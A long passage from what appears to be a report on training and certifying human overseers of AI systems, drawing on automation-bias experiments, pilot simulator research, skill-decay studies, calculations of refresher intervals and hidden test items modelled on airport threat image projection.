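Even a single failure can make people more careful. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students to diagnose seven faults by hand and then gave them a 45-minute test. Only students who passed entered the main experiment, so all the participants were in effect certified. The researchers also told them to check every diagnosis before accepting it.

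The assistant gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis for the first fault. After that, it was right either five or 20 times in a row before giving a final wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the assistant fail before followed this final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

The nine had passed a test of finding faults unaided, so they had the skill to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but they did not apply it properly once a machine had supplied an answer. A certification test for overseers should therefore have the AI system running and offering advice, some of it bad, because a test of solving the same problems alone does not measure whether candidates will notice bad advice.

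The early failure also had a lasting effect on how thoroughly people checked. Among the students who went on to 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen a failure looked at 97 per cent of the relevant readings over the two hours, against 92 per cent for the others. They didn't take significantly longer to decide. Their trust in the assistant fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly.

The researchers had expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make people more careless, but they found no significant effect. Among students who had not seen a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with three of 22 after 20. With groups this small, the result is weak evidence that long reliable runs are harmless. A two-hour experiment also can't reproduce the experience of an AI overseer, who may see thousands of correct outputs between faults.

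The researchers told the students that the session would last five half-hour blocks, longer than it actually did, so nobody could tell when the end was near and prepare for a final trick. Doing the same would be useful in any simulator test.

### Looking without seeing

Eleven students in that experiment followed the assistant's last wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other five had looked at all of them and followed the diagnosis even though the readings contradicted it.

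Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had decided. They asked what the assistant had proposed, which readings the person had looked at and how those readings related to one another. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. The fifth apparently noticed the contradiction but followed the advice anyway.

These numbers are tiny, but Bahner and colleagues found the same thing. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have exposed it. An activity log showing that an overseer opened all the evidence is therefore poor proof that they really checked it. A deployer who relies on such logs could end up with staff who open every screen but approve everything.

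The logs are more useful for finding people who don't look. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, when the assistant was still right. Those who later followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at only 49 per cent, so careless checking was visible well before it caused an error. This could help with the shortage of faulty outputs, one of the main difficulties in testing overseers. An instructor can watch how a trainee checks sound outputs, which are plentiful, and correct bad habits early.

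The instructor also has to ask questions to identify trainees who look at a reading without taking it in. In one simple exercise, trainees say what a reading should show if the AI system is right, and then open it. Someone who has predicted a falling pressure is much less likely to overlook a steady one. None of these experiments tested this exercise, but it addresses the mistake that the four students made.

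### The case against relying on training

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as novices. It also finds that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the failure to monitor a system closely enough.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "prevent". Preventing a bias means getting rid of it, and no experiment described here has done that. Even in the most encouraging one, two of the 44 students who had seen a failure still followed the next wrong diagnosis. Ordinary practice also differs from practice with failures, because people who practise with an assistant that works learn to rely on it.

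The findings still conflict, because training with missing alarms had no effect on how often people followed wrong advice. The review is right that training can't eliminate the problem, but that doesn't make training pointless. Where a missed failure could kill someone, the employer needs another safeguard besides the overseer, however good the training is.

### Familiar and unfamiliar emergencies

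The AutoCAMS students were beginners, but Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested experienced professionals. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator of their own aircraft. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes the results.

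All 18 pilots responded correctly when an emergency came in the form they knew from training. When the same emergencies arose in circumstances that differed from the usual drills, the pilots took longer to respond, frequently struggled and sometimes made critical errors. They needed the same procedures as before, but first had to work out which emergency they were in.

Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills leave out recognition. Pilots in training usually know what is about to happen and when, so they practise the response but not recognising when they need it. Casner's advice to trainers was "Change it up and sometimes take them by surprise."

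The same pilots faced both versions, so differences in ability between people can't explain the result. The researchers did not report how surprised the pilots were, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from surprise and how much from the unfamiliar circumstances. The distinction hardly matters for a certifying employer, because real failures tend to be both surprising and unfamiliar.

The result is a problem for anyone who certifies people with standard scenarios, because all 18 pilots would have passed a test in the familiar form. If they were a random sample, an examiner could then be 95 per cent confident that at least 85 per cent of such pilots would respond correctly, but only to emergencies in the form tested. The NRC sensibly guards against this problem by insisting on new scenarios and on early signs that don't always lead to the same failure.

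### Varied practice

A later experiment in the Netherlands tested Casner's advice. Researchers put 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them rarely flew. Each pilot practised for about half an hour, in 14 short runs in which either an engine or the rudder failed.

Ten of the pilots knew in advance what would fail, and they repeated the same failure several times before moving on to another. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the types of failure alternated, and the side, the timing and the wind varied. After the first run of each pair, the researchers told this group what had failed and how to respond. These pilots took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two courses by that performance would have preferred the predictable one.

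The main test combined the practised failures in a new way. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group made a loss of roll control worse by adding power.

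The pilots with varied practice were not significantly quicker to name the failures in the test than those with predictable practice, but they handled them better. They used less power at low speed and were more likely to balance the aircraft by setting the two engines differently. Afterwards, they said the events had been easier to understand. Varied practice seems to have taught them how the aircraft behaves when its thrust is uneven, which the predictable group could complete its practice without learning.

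The experiment also included a failure that neither group had practised, in which the airspeed display gradually began to read too low. The varied group had no significant advantage on this failure, and both groups took about two minutes on average to name it. Varied practice helped people deal with new combinations of failures they knew, but there was no sign that it helped them spot a completely different kind.

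The experiment had ten pilots in each group and tested them soon after practice, so it can't show how large the benefit is or how long it lasts. Still, nine landings against two is a striking difference for half an hour of training that needed no extra simulator time.

Training for AI overseers should vary everything except the principle that trainees need to learn, because a trainee who sees the same scene ten times may only learn to recognise that scene. A course on stopped school buses, for example, could show the buses from behind and from the front, in rain and in low sun, with other cars stopping in some scenes and driving past in others.

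### When a failure comes as a surprise

Surprise makes people respond less well even when they have practised the right response minutes earlier. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), 20 pilots practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The standard response starts with disconnecting the automatic controls and lowering the nose. The pilots repeated the last practice stall until they could lower the nose quickly and firmly enough, which took some of them five attempts.

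Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, and half had the surprise first. For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot it would happen when the aircraft crossed a certain landmark. For the surprise, they pretended the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to look down and rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles.

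The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. They all knew the procedure and had just carried it out, but they were expecting an experiment about illusions and first had to realise that they were in a stall. They were also looking away from the instruments, so the result probably reflects distraction as well as surprise. An overseer who is answering another request when a failure begins would be both distracted and surprised.

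Examiners should also account for surprise when they judge response times. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* cites the engineering professor David Woods, who has found that pilots tend to react faster in a simulator than in flight. A response that takes five to ten seconds in the simulator might take twice as long in the air. If an overseer has ten seconds to stop a car and needs eight in the test, examiners should treat that result as a warning.

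One remedy is to teach people to recover from surprise itself. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the airline KLM tested this approach in *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study for the European aviation regulator, EASA. They developed a short technique for pilots to use after an unexpected event and trained 40 KLM pilots in it, within the time an airline normally has for recurrent training. Afterwards the pilots were better at gathering information following a surprise. Classroom teaching combined with coaching in the simulator worked better than classroom teaching alone, though the researchers concluded that pilots would need more repetition for lasting results.

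This is promising, because an employer can't list every failure in advance. EASA's report makes the same argument, based on a review of accident and incident reports in which almost any event could become a damaging surprise. But better information gathering is only a step towards the right decision, and the pilots were volunteers. Until someone shows that such a technique helps overseers catch more AI failures, employers should use it only alongside practice on specific failures.

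The report also describes how people who know the outcome of an unexpected event tend to judge it as less surprising than it was, and so underestimate how much they have to learn from it. In a debriefing, a trainee who has just missed a fault may sincerely believe that they nearly caught it. Instructors can prevent this by asking trainees to write down what they think is happening before they are told the answer.

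### Training that teaches the wrong lesson

A simulator can also teach people habits that are wrong outside it. Pilots who notice a problem at high speed on the runway must decide almost at once whether to take off or brake. In the simulator, that problem is typically an engine failure. Patrick Veillette, a retired pilot who wrote the Aviation Week article, searched a large collection of pilots' reports and found 175 cases of business jets abandoning a high-speed take-off, only two of them because of engine trouble. Across three American databases, more than 96 per cent of such cases had other causes, and a burst tyre was four times as likely as an engine failure.

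Simulator courses concentrate on engine failure, one of the rarer causes of abandoned take-offs, so pilots learn that almost any oddity during a simulated take-off means a failed engine. That shortcut works in the simulator but is unreliable on a real runway. Boeing engineers who analysed 69 abandoned take-offs found that the crew had misread the cause in just over half. Training may not be to blame for all of those mistakes, since pilots have little time to think and a burst tyre can feel like many other problems. Even so, such a heavy emphasis on engine failure is hard to justify.

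A subtler problem with stall training is that it may cause *negative transfer*, in which practice makes later performance worse. Pilots should respond immediately when a warning indicates that a stall is near. But to practise recovering from a full stall, they first have to get into one, so an instructor may ask them to ignore the warning. European guidance from 2013 describes this kind of exercise. Pilots who train this way may learn to tolerate an alarm that should prompt them to act.

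Trainers of AI overseers could easily make the same mistakes. To practise taking control of a car that has drifted out of its lane, trainees have to let it drift, but on the road they should act at the first sign of drifting. The instructor can avoid teaching them to wait by starting the exercise with the car already out of its lane. A trainee who always sees an abnormal value highlighted before a forced error will learn to look for the highlighting. If half the outputs in training are faulty, people may learn to reject too many, so a course also needs plenty of sound outputs.

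### What people miss when they check AI systems

The experiments above trained people and then tested them. Research on people who use actual AI tools more often measures what they miss without trying to help them catch more. This research is useful for choosing which failures to practise, but it can't show that the practice works.

In the trial of knee scans that Bauer cites, for example, the same clinicians made diagnoses both with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, which is different from the rate at which they followed wrong advice.

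Suppose an AI system is wrong about 100 scans. One group of clinicians follows it on 10 of them and makes 12 other errors, so automation bias accounts for 10 of their 22 errors, or 45.5 per cent. Another group follows it on 50 and makes 60 other errors, which gives the same percentage. But the first group caught 90 per cent of the system's mistakes and the second only 50 per cent, so an employer who wants to know how well people catch AI errors needs this detection rate.

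Wrong recommendations from an AI system have also made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate in reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the system. In one experiment with pilots, by contrast, experienced people were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation failed to report. An employer therefore can't assume that senior staff don't need the test.

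In airport screening, a machine's advice can misdirect people without being a wrong diagnosis. Some X-ray machines highlight the part of a bag that might contain explosives. In an experiment, screeners missed more knives when the machine highlighted a different part of the image than when it highlighted nothing. The researchers' remedy was to change how the machine and the screeners share the work, for instance by letting the machine decide about its own alarms. If a highlight reliably draws people's eyes to the wrong place, redesigning the screen may well do more good than telling them to look elsewhere.

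The heart-recording experiment by Schlicker and colleagues suggested that gradual decline is even harder to notice. Immediate feedback doesn't necessarily solve this. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people learned straight away whether each of their decisions was right while the reliability of an automated aid changed. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability and did not follow the later changes. An overseer probably needs a running count of errors, and practice in acting on it, more than another reminder to stay alert.

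How far the training results apply to AI overseers depends largely on whether the overseers can check the AI's output. The AutoCAMS students could always find readings that settled whether the assistant was right. A doctor who overrules an insulin dose based on abnormal blood values has the same advantage. Someone who reads an AI system's summary of a hundred documents may have no practical way to verify it except by reading the documents. Failure training can make this person more suspicious without helping them tell which summaries are wrong.

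### What to put in a simulator course

The evidence supports starting with manual skill. Trainees should learn to judge cases without the AI system, because they can't recognise a wrong answer if they don't know how to find the right one. They should then work with the system and meet each kind of failure it can produce, as in this outline:

| Failure | Exercise | What the trainee has to do |
|---|---|---|
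| The system reports nothing | A fault begins during a quiet period | Find it without a prompt |
| The advice is wrong | A confident recommendation conflicts with evidence on another screen | Find the conflict and explain it |
| The system draws attention to the wrong place | A real hazard appears away from the highlighted area | Search the rest of the scene |
| The system gradually gets worse | Accuracy falls over an hour while a counter shows recent errors | Report the trend and ask for a review |
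| The system needs help at a bad moment | A request arrives during another task | Respond correctly and in time |

Training people to recognise failures need not take long, since one or two failures were enough to change how people behaved in the spacecraft experiments. Showing two examples of each of the five kinds would take ten failures. If one output in ten is faulty, the trainee would see 100 outputs, which takes less than two hours at a minute each. The hour of gradual decline needs a separate session. Instructors should explain each failure soon after it happens and vary the scenes from the beginning.

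The results conflict on what failure training improves. The students who practised with missing alarms noticed more unreported faults, whereas the pilots with varied practice were no quicker to identify failures but handled them better. The tasks may explain the difference, since a broken valve in AutoCAMS is easy to overlook and simple to repair, while a pilot is unlikely to miss a failing engine but may well mishandle it. An employer should work out whether its operators are more likely to miss failures or mishandle them, and plan practice accordingly. Waymo's remote assistants mostly need help with noticing and interpreting, while Tesla's operators, judging by their low-speed crashes, need more practice at driving.

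It is also uncertain whether people can learn to recognise kinds of failure they haven't practised. The KLM training suggests that some habits, such as gathering information before acting, are useful after many kinds of surprise. But practice with missing alarms didn't help students handle wrong diagnoses, and practice with engine and rudder problems didn't noticeably help pilots handle a false airspeed reading. Until there is better evidence, employers should assume that trainees will recognise few kinds of failure beyond those they have practised.

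For this reason, the final test should include at least one kind of failure that the course didn't cover. If the instructors have taught every kind they can think of, someone outside the training team should invent the new one. Candidates will probably do worse on it than on the rest of the test, and the employer should report that result separately. This part of the test most closely resembles the first time a new version of the system fails unexpectedly.

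## Studies of skill loss and the choice of refresher interval

Most experiments on failure training test people within days of practice, but a certificate has to last much longer. Neither Waymo's six-month interval nor the two years allowed for American reactor operators comes with published evidence about how quickly skills fade. Psychologists have studied such forgetting since the early 1900s, though usually in tasks much simpler than supervising an AI system.

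### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles. In a typical experiment, people learned a task, went without practice for a while and were then retested. Their performance fell by 0.95 standard deviations on average. An average trainee who lost that much would score lower than about five in six trainees had at the end of training.

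The average loss did not grow steadily with time. It was about 1.0 standard deviation after a week or less, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.4 after three to six months. The studies used different tasks and different people at each interval, so these averages don't form a forgetting curve, and the smaller loss at one to three months doesn't show that people regained the skill.

A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People who didn't use a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. An overseer back from long leave may therefore answer requests almost as quickly as before but get more of them wrong, which an employer who tracks only response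 times could miss.

In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind that analysis, Tatel (2023) gives two reasons for caution. Nearly half of the intervals were a week or shorter, so the estimates for longer gaps are less secure. Many researchers also reported only an average over several retest attempts. People start to relearn on the first attempt, so the true loss is probably larger than reported. Examiners should score the first attempt, because someone facing a real failure gets only one.

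Overseers keep working between tests, which should slow their loss of skill. Tatel found that people who had even occasional chances to perform a task, including an earlier retest, lost accuracy more slowly. But faults are rare, so overseers do routine work all day and may practise catching faults, the important part of the job, only about once a week. They also learn nothing from the faults they miss unless someone tells them.

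### Hand skills, procedures and diagnosis

In the analysis by Arthur and colleagues, performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The result for mental tasks is more relevant to most overseers, who need little manual skill but have to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is.

The clearest comparison comes from airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two of the 16 ever practised flying with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off. The pilots were somewhat rusty but could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand.

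The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handles. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made some instruments give false readings. When one altimeter was wrong, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a compass display was wrong, 15 pilots noticed a problem and nine diagnosed it.

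The pilots were better at noticing a problem than at checking and diagnosing it, so a retest that ends when the candidate notices something odd would miss most of the weakness. However, Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not show that their diagnosis had got worse. For evidence of a decline, they cite a 1971 experiment in which newly trained pilots did not fly for four months. Those pilots kept their hand skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

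American flying rules make a similar distinction. A private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after six months. This is one of the few cases where the type of skill seems to have influenced the interval.

Time at work doesn't necessarily maintain diagnostic skill. In the 747 experiment, the researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more had more trouble when the airspeed readings failed (mind-wandering had a correlation of 0.76 with the number of stall warnings). Perhaps these pilots had stopped following what the automation was doing and so lost practice, or perhaps they were less attentive people. In either case, a rule that counts only shifts worked, such as the minimum for reactor operators, gives an overseer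 full credit for shifts spent daydreaming.

Hand skills can fade too if people never learned them well. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that beginners kept about 76 per cent of their gain in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors, though the second figure could be anywhere from 25 to 92 per cent. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, people who stopped practising keyhole suturing lost most of their improvement within six months, while those who practised at home lost none. Tesla's operators, who may have to steer a car remotely, should not assume that one course will keep them skilled for years.

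Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, provide the best evidence that skill at diagnosing faults can last. They trained 25 people for about six hours on an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation used in the failure-training experiments. Eight months later, 17 of them came back without having practised. Their first diagnosis was wrong for 18.2 per cent of faults, compared with 13.1 per cent before the break, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

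With only 17 participants, though, the study would often miss a real loss of that size, and a 40 per cent increase in wrong diagnoses would matter to an employer. The participants also had a fault-finding guide, which may have protected their accuracy. The result suggests that skill did not collapse completely, but it can't rule out a smaller, still important decline.

Half of the participants in that experiment had learned to follow step-by-step procedures, and after the break they took 131 seconds on average to identify a fault, up from 92. The others had learned how the parts of the system affect one another, and their average rose only from 109 seconds to 113. Teaching overseers why an AI system fails, as well as what to do about it, may be an easy way to make their training last.

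### What refreshers achieve

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds of refresher in experiments with 240 engineering students and analysed the results of 226. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour. The first group practised the start-up four times with a manual, the second did it once without help, as a test, and the third did written exercises such as putting the steps in order. A fourth group had no refresher. After another week, everyone started the plant from memory.

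The table shows the students' mistakes at that final test as a share of all possible mistakes. At the end of the original training, the groups averaged between 11 and 27 per cent.

| Start-up task | Four practice runs | One test run | Written exercises | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Last steps depend on a temperature reading | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
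| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

In the simplest task, the output of students who had no refresher fell over two weeks from 337 litres of purified product to 83, while the output of those who practised fell from 329 to 207. The students had only two hours of training, so an experienced overseer would probably forget more slowly, but a newly certified one may need the first refresher within weeks.

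Practice led to the fewest mistakes in all three tasks, though its advantage over the test run was statistically clear only in the second. The comparison is also a little unfair to testing, because the practice group had four attempts and the test group had one. Employers should still treat a retest alone as a weak refresher. After a test, overseers should practise what they got wrong.

These students were recalling a procedure, which an overseer can often look up. In *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) reviewed 58 studies of harder skills, those used for complex mental work in highly automated settings. They conclude that even minor refreshers slow skill loss, but note that there is little research on refreshers for this kind of work.

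Medicine has the most direct comparison of intervals. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2018), researchers randomly assigned nurses to practise resuscitation every one, three, six or 12 months for a year, with feedback and coaching. Those who practised monthly had significantly better skills than the other groups. They also practised more often, so the trial can't separate the effect of spacing from that of extra practice, but this matters less to an employer choosing a schedule, because a shorter interval also means more practice.

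The wider evidence tentatively supports the same conclusion. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a systematic review, associates spaced training with better retention than a single session, but several of its studies had a considerable risk of bias and many followed people only briefly. European guidelines recommend repeating resuscitation training every two years, although *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality* notes that nobody has established the best interval. Employers shouldn't expect to find an established interval for AI oversight when researchers haven't found one for chest compressions, which a manikin can measure precisely.

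### Losing skill while working with AI

People who use an AI system every day may lose some of the ability they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which at the end of 2021 introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied how 19 experienced doctors performed when the tool was switched off.

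The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that this share fell from 28.4 per cent in 795 examinations before the centres introduced the tool to 22.4 per cent in 648 unassisted examinations afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network puts the plausible range for the drop at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It also reports that exposure to AI still predicted a lower share when the analysis included the patients' age and sex.

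A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. That may be too strong, because the comparison of examinations before and after the tool's introduction was not randomised. Chance decided only which of the later examinations used the tool. A change in workload or in the patients' health over those months could explain some of the drop. A stronger study would follow similar centres without the tool over the same period.

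Doctors who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in about three months. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing out possible adenomas, and searched less actively without it. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. If the doctors had lost the habit of searching actively but could still recognise adenomas, a yearly lecture on adenomas wouldn't help much, but regular work without the AI might.

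The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, recommends that anyone who oversees AI practise without it, and compares this to pilots flying without the autopilot. But pilots who switch off the autopilot mostly practise hand flying, the skill that lasts best. Overseers should instead spend their sessions without AI judging difficult cases. They can use old cases with known answers, so that no patient or passenger has to go without the AI system so someone can train.

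### Calculating an interval

An employer can work out a refresher interval from the detection rate just after training, the lowest rate it will accept and the speed of the loss. A simple model assumes that the detection rate falls by the same proportion each month:

p(t) = p0 × exp(−kt)

Here p(t) is the detection rate after t months, p0 is the rate at the start and k is the speed of the loss. The rate reaches a chosen floor after

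t = ln(p0/floor)/k

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that overseers detect 95 per cent of faults after training and 80 per cent six months later. Then k is ln(0.95/0.80)/6, or about 0.0286 a month. If the floor is 85 per cent, detection falls to it after ln(0.95/0.85)/0.0286, or about 3.9 months. The floor can come from the risk formula.

The interval depends heavily on k. It would be about a year if detection fell only to 90 per cent in six months, and just over two months if detection fell to 70 per cent. The shape of the curve matters less, as long as the floor lies between the two measured rates. In the main example, a straight line gives 4.0 months and a curve that levels off at 70 per cent gives 3.3. But the three curves give detection rates of 67, 65 and 74 per cent after a year, so it is unwise to extend any of them far beyond the last measurement.

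Real skills sometimes level off. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students who had learned resuscitation. Retention of the skill was 90 per cent after one month, 74 per cent after 18 months, 62 per cent after 30 months and 61 per cent after 42 months. The suggested refresher interval, based on a minimum of 70 per cent, was 18 to 24 months. This is the same kind of calculation, although the study tested different students at each delay and nobody has shown that 70 per cent is good enough for a patient.

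An employer cannot take k from the meta-analyses, because they measure losses in standard deviations. A loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month is 0.4 percentage points if newly trained overseers' detection rates have a standard deviation of five points, and 1.2 points if it is 15. The employer needs its own data, and the best way to get it is to assign overseers at random to a first retest after, say, one, three or six months, because testing the same people repeatedly would slow the loss. Each retest should come before any refresher, use new faults of equal difficulty and record false alarms as well as detections. Test items hidden in normal work could add results at many other delays.

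Even a fairly large study leaves the refresher interval uncertain. If 30 overseers each face 20 faults after six months and detect 80 per cent overall, the true rate could plausibly be between 77 and 83 per cent. That uncertainty alone means the interval could be between about three and five months.

An average can also hide people who need a refresher much sooner. Suppose that after six months half of the overseers still detect 95 per cent of faults and the other half detect 65 per cent. The average is 80 per cent, so the formula again gives 3.9 months. The first half wouldn't need a refresher by then, but the second half would have fallen below the floor before the end of the second month and would be detecting only about 74 per cent of faults.

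### Choosing a schedule

A fixed calendar is the simplest refresher schedule. It is easy to plan and audit, and nobody gets overlooked, but it treats the two halves of that group alike.

Adapting the interval to each person's results would be more efficient. Someone who does well in a retest could wait longer for the next one, and someone who does badly could come back sooner. But individual scores are noisy. A person whose true detection rate is 85 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of catching at least 18 of 20 faults and so appearing ready for a longer interval. Employers should therefore shorten an interval after one bad result but lengthen it only after several good ones. More precise models of individual forgetting are at an early stage. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, by ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, describes a preliminary study with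 five military controllers.

Short, frequent practice has the best support, mainly from resuscitation training. It also suits AI oversight, because an overseer can judge a few recorded cases at an ordinary workstation. The objection is the time it takes, which the invented example can illustrate. Suppose an overseer meets 40 faults a month, and each refresher takes two hours and restores the detection rate to 95 per cent.

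| Refresher interval | Refresher hours a year | Detection rate just before a refresher | Faults missed a year (of 480) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 67% | 94 |
| 6 months | 4 | 80% | 61 |
| 3 months | 8 | 87% | 43 |
| 1 month | 24 | 92% | 30 |

Moving from yearly to half-yearly refreshers prevents 33 misses for two extra hours of training, or less than four minutes each. Moving from quarterly to monthly prevents another 13 for 16 extra hours, or about an hour and a quarter each. If faults were ten times rarer, moving from quarterly to monthly would take nearly 13 hours of training for each miss prevented. That would be well worth it for faults involving school buses, but not for misspelt street names.

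The yearly schedule is probably less effective than the table suggests, since two hours may not be enough to restore a skill that has faded for a year. The monthly schedule may also take less time than the table shows, because people who have forgotten little need shorter sessions. A sensible compromise is to practise briefly every month on the few failures that could seriously hurt someone, and to cover the rest in a longer session two to four times a year.

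### When the AI system changes

All of these schedules are set as if the job stays the same while the person forgets. An update to an AI system can change the job overnight by altering which mistakes the system makes, how often it makes them or how they look on the screen. The World Economic Forum makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, which it says largely assumes a stable relationship between what people can do and what the machine can do.

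Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in every 1,000 outputs. Eight are of a familiar kind, which an overseer detects 98 per cent of the time, and two are of a harder kind, which the overseer detects 83 per cent of the time, so the overall detection rate is 95 per cent. An update then removes six of the familiar mistakes but introduces six of a new kind, which the overseer detects only half the time.

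The system still fails on 1 per cent of outputs, and the overseer is as good as before at spotting the old mistakes, but the overall detection rate has fallen to 66 per cent and nearly seven times as many mistakes get through. The certificate was accurate when the employer issued it, but it covered the overseer's skill with a version of the system that is no longer in use. A refresher on the old failures would probably make little difference, because practice with one kind of failure often does little to help people detect another.

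If a system changes every week, retesting everyone after each update would be impractical, and most updates probably don't justify it. Before releasing a new version to overseers, the employer can run the old and new versions on the same large set of cases and compare their mistakes. If the mistakes are similar and the screen looks the same, existing certificates can remain valid. If a new kind of mistake appears, overseers need to see examples of it and pass a short test on it before they supervise the new version alone. If that kind of mistake is dangerous, the test should include 29 varied examples, because catching all of them would support a claim that the person detects at least 90 per cent of such mistakes.

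Employers can time refreshers to changes in the AI system only if they know when it has changed. An employer that rents its system from another company may not hear about every update, so the contract should require notice. The employer can also run a fixed set of cases through the system every week and check whether any answers have changed. Refreshers should still happen at regular intervals as well, because overseers forget even when the system stays the same.

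## Hidden tests during normal work

People taking a retest know to expect faults, however well the employer times it. Airports avoid this problem by testing security staff without warning. Their X-ray machines insert artificial weapons into pictures of real bags. This method, *threat image projection*, is the best-studied use of hidden test items. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote about radar operators and factory inspectors in 1964.

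### An artificial weapon in a real bag

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport. The airport's threat image projection software chose about one cabin bag in 34 at random and merged its X-ray image with a threat from a library of about 1,000 prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other items.

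A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the machine immediately showed whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener checked the bag again without it, in case the bag also contained a real threat. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag. The system stored every hit and miss, and airports often add these up every six months. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also pay bonuses or impose penalties.

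The artificial weapon in an airport screening test exists only on the screen, so missing it doesn't put a weapon on a plane. A planted error in an AI system's output can be more dangerous, because someone may act on it.

Cabin screening gives a poor measure of false alarms because screeners reject many bags for good reasons unrelated to weapons, such as a large bottle of water, and the machine doesn't separate these rejections from mistakes. Staff who screen hold baggage usually sit away from the passengers, so the software can show them entire fictional bags, some with a bomb and some without. AI overseers who work only from a screen are in a similar position. Their employer could insert complete recorded cases, some faulty and some sound, and measure how often they miss faults and how often they raise false alarms.

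### How many insertions a fair score needs

Hofer and Schwaninger reported how many months of data a repeatable score needs, but that figure is of little use to an employer who inserts faults at a different rate. Buser and colleagues counted insertions instead of months. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. A reliability of 0.8 means 80 per cent of the variation comes from real differences.

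They split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. Reliability then rose with the number of insertions almost exactly as a standard formula predicts:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. Doubling a test's length therefore raises a reliability of 0.7 to 0.82. The last column below applies the airport's figures to an overseer who handles 200 outputs a shift, of which 2.9 per cent are planted faults.

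| Reliability | Suitable use | Insertions needed, on average | Range over eight half-years | Shifts for an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | First indication, or comparing groups | 125 | 93–189 | 22 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about a person, such as remedial training | 214 | 159–324 | 37 |
| 0.9 | The same decisions, with more confidence | 481 | 357–728 | 83 |

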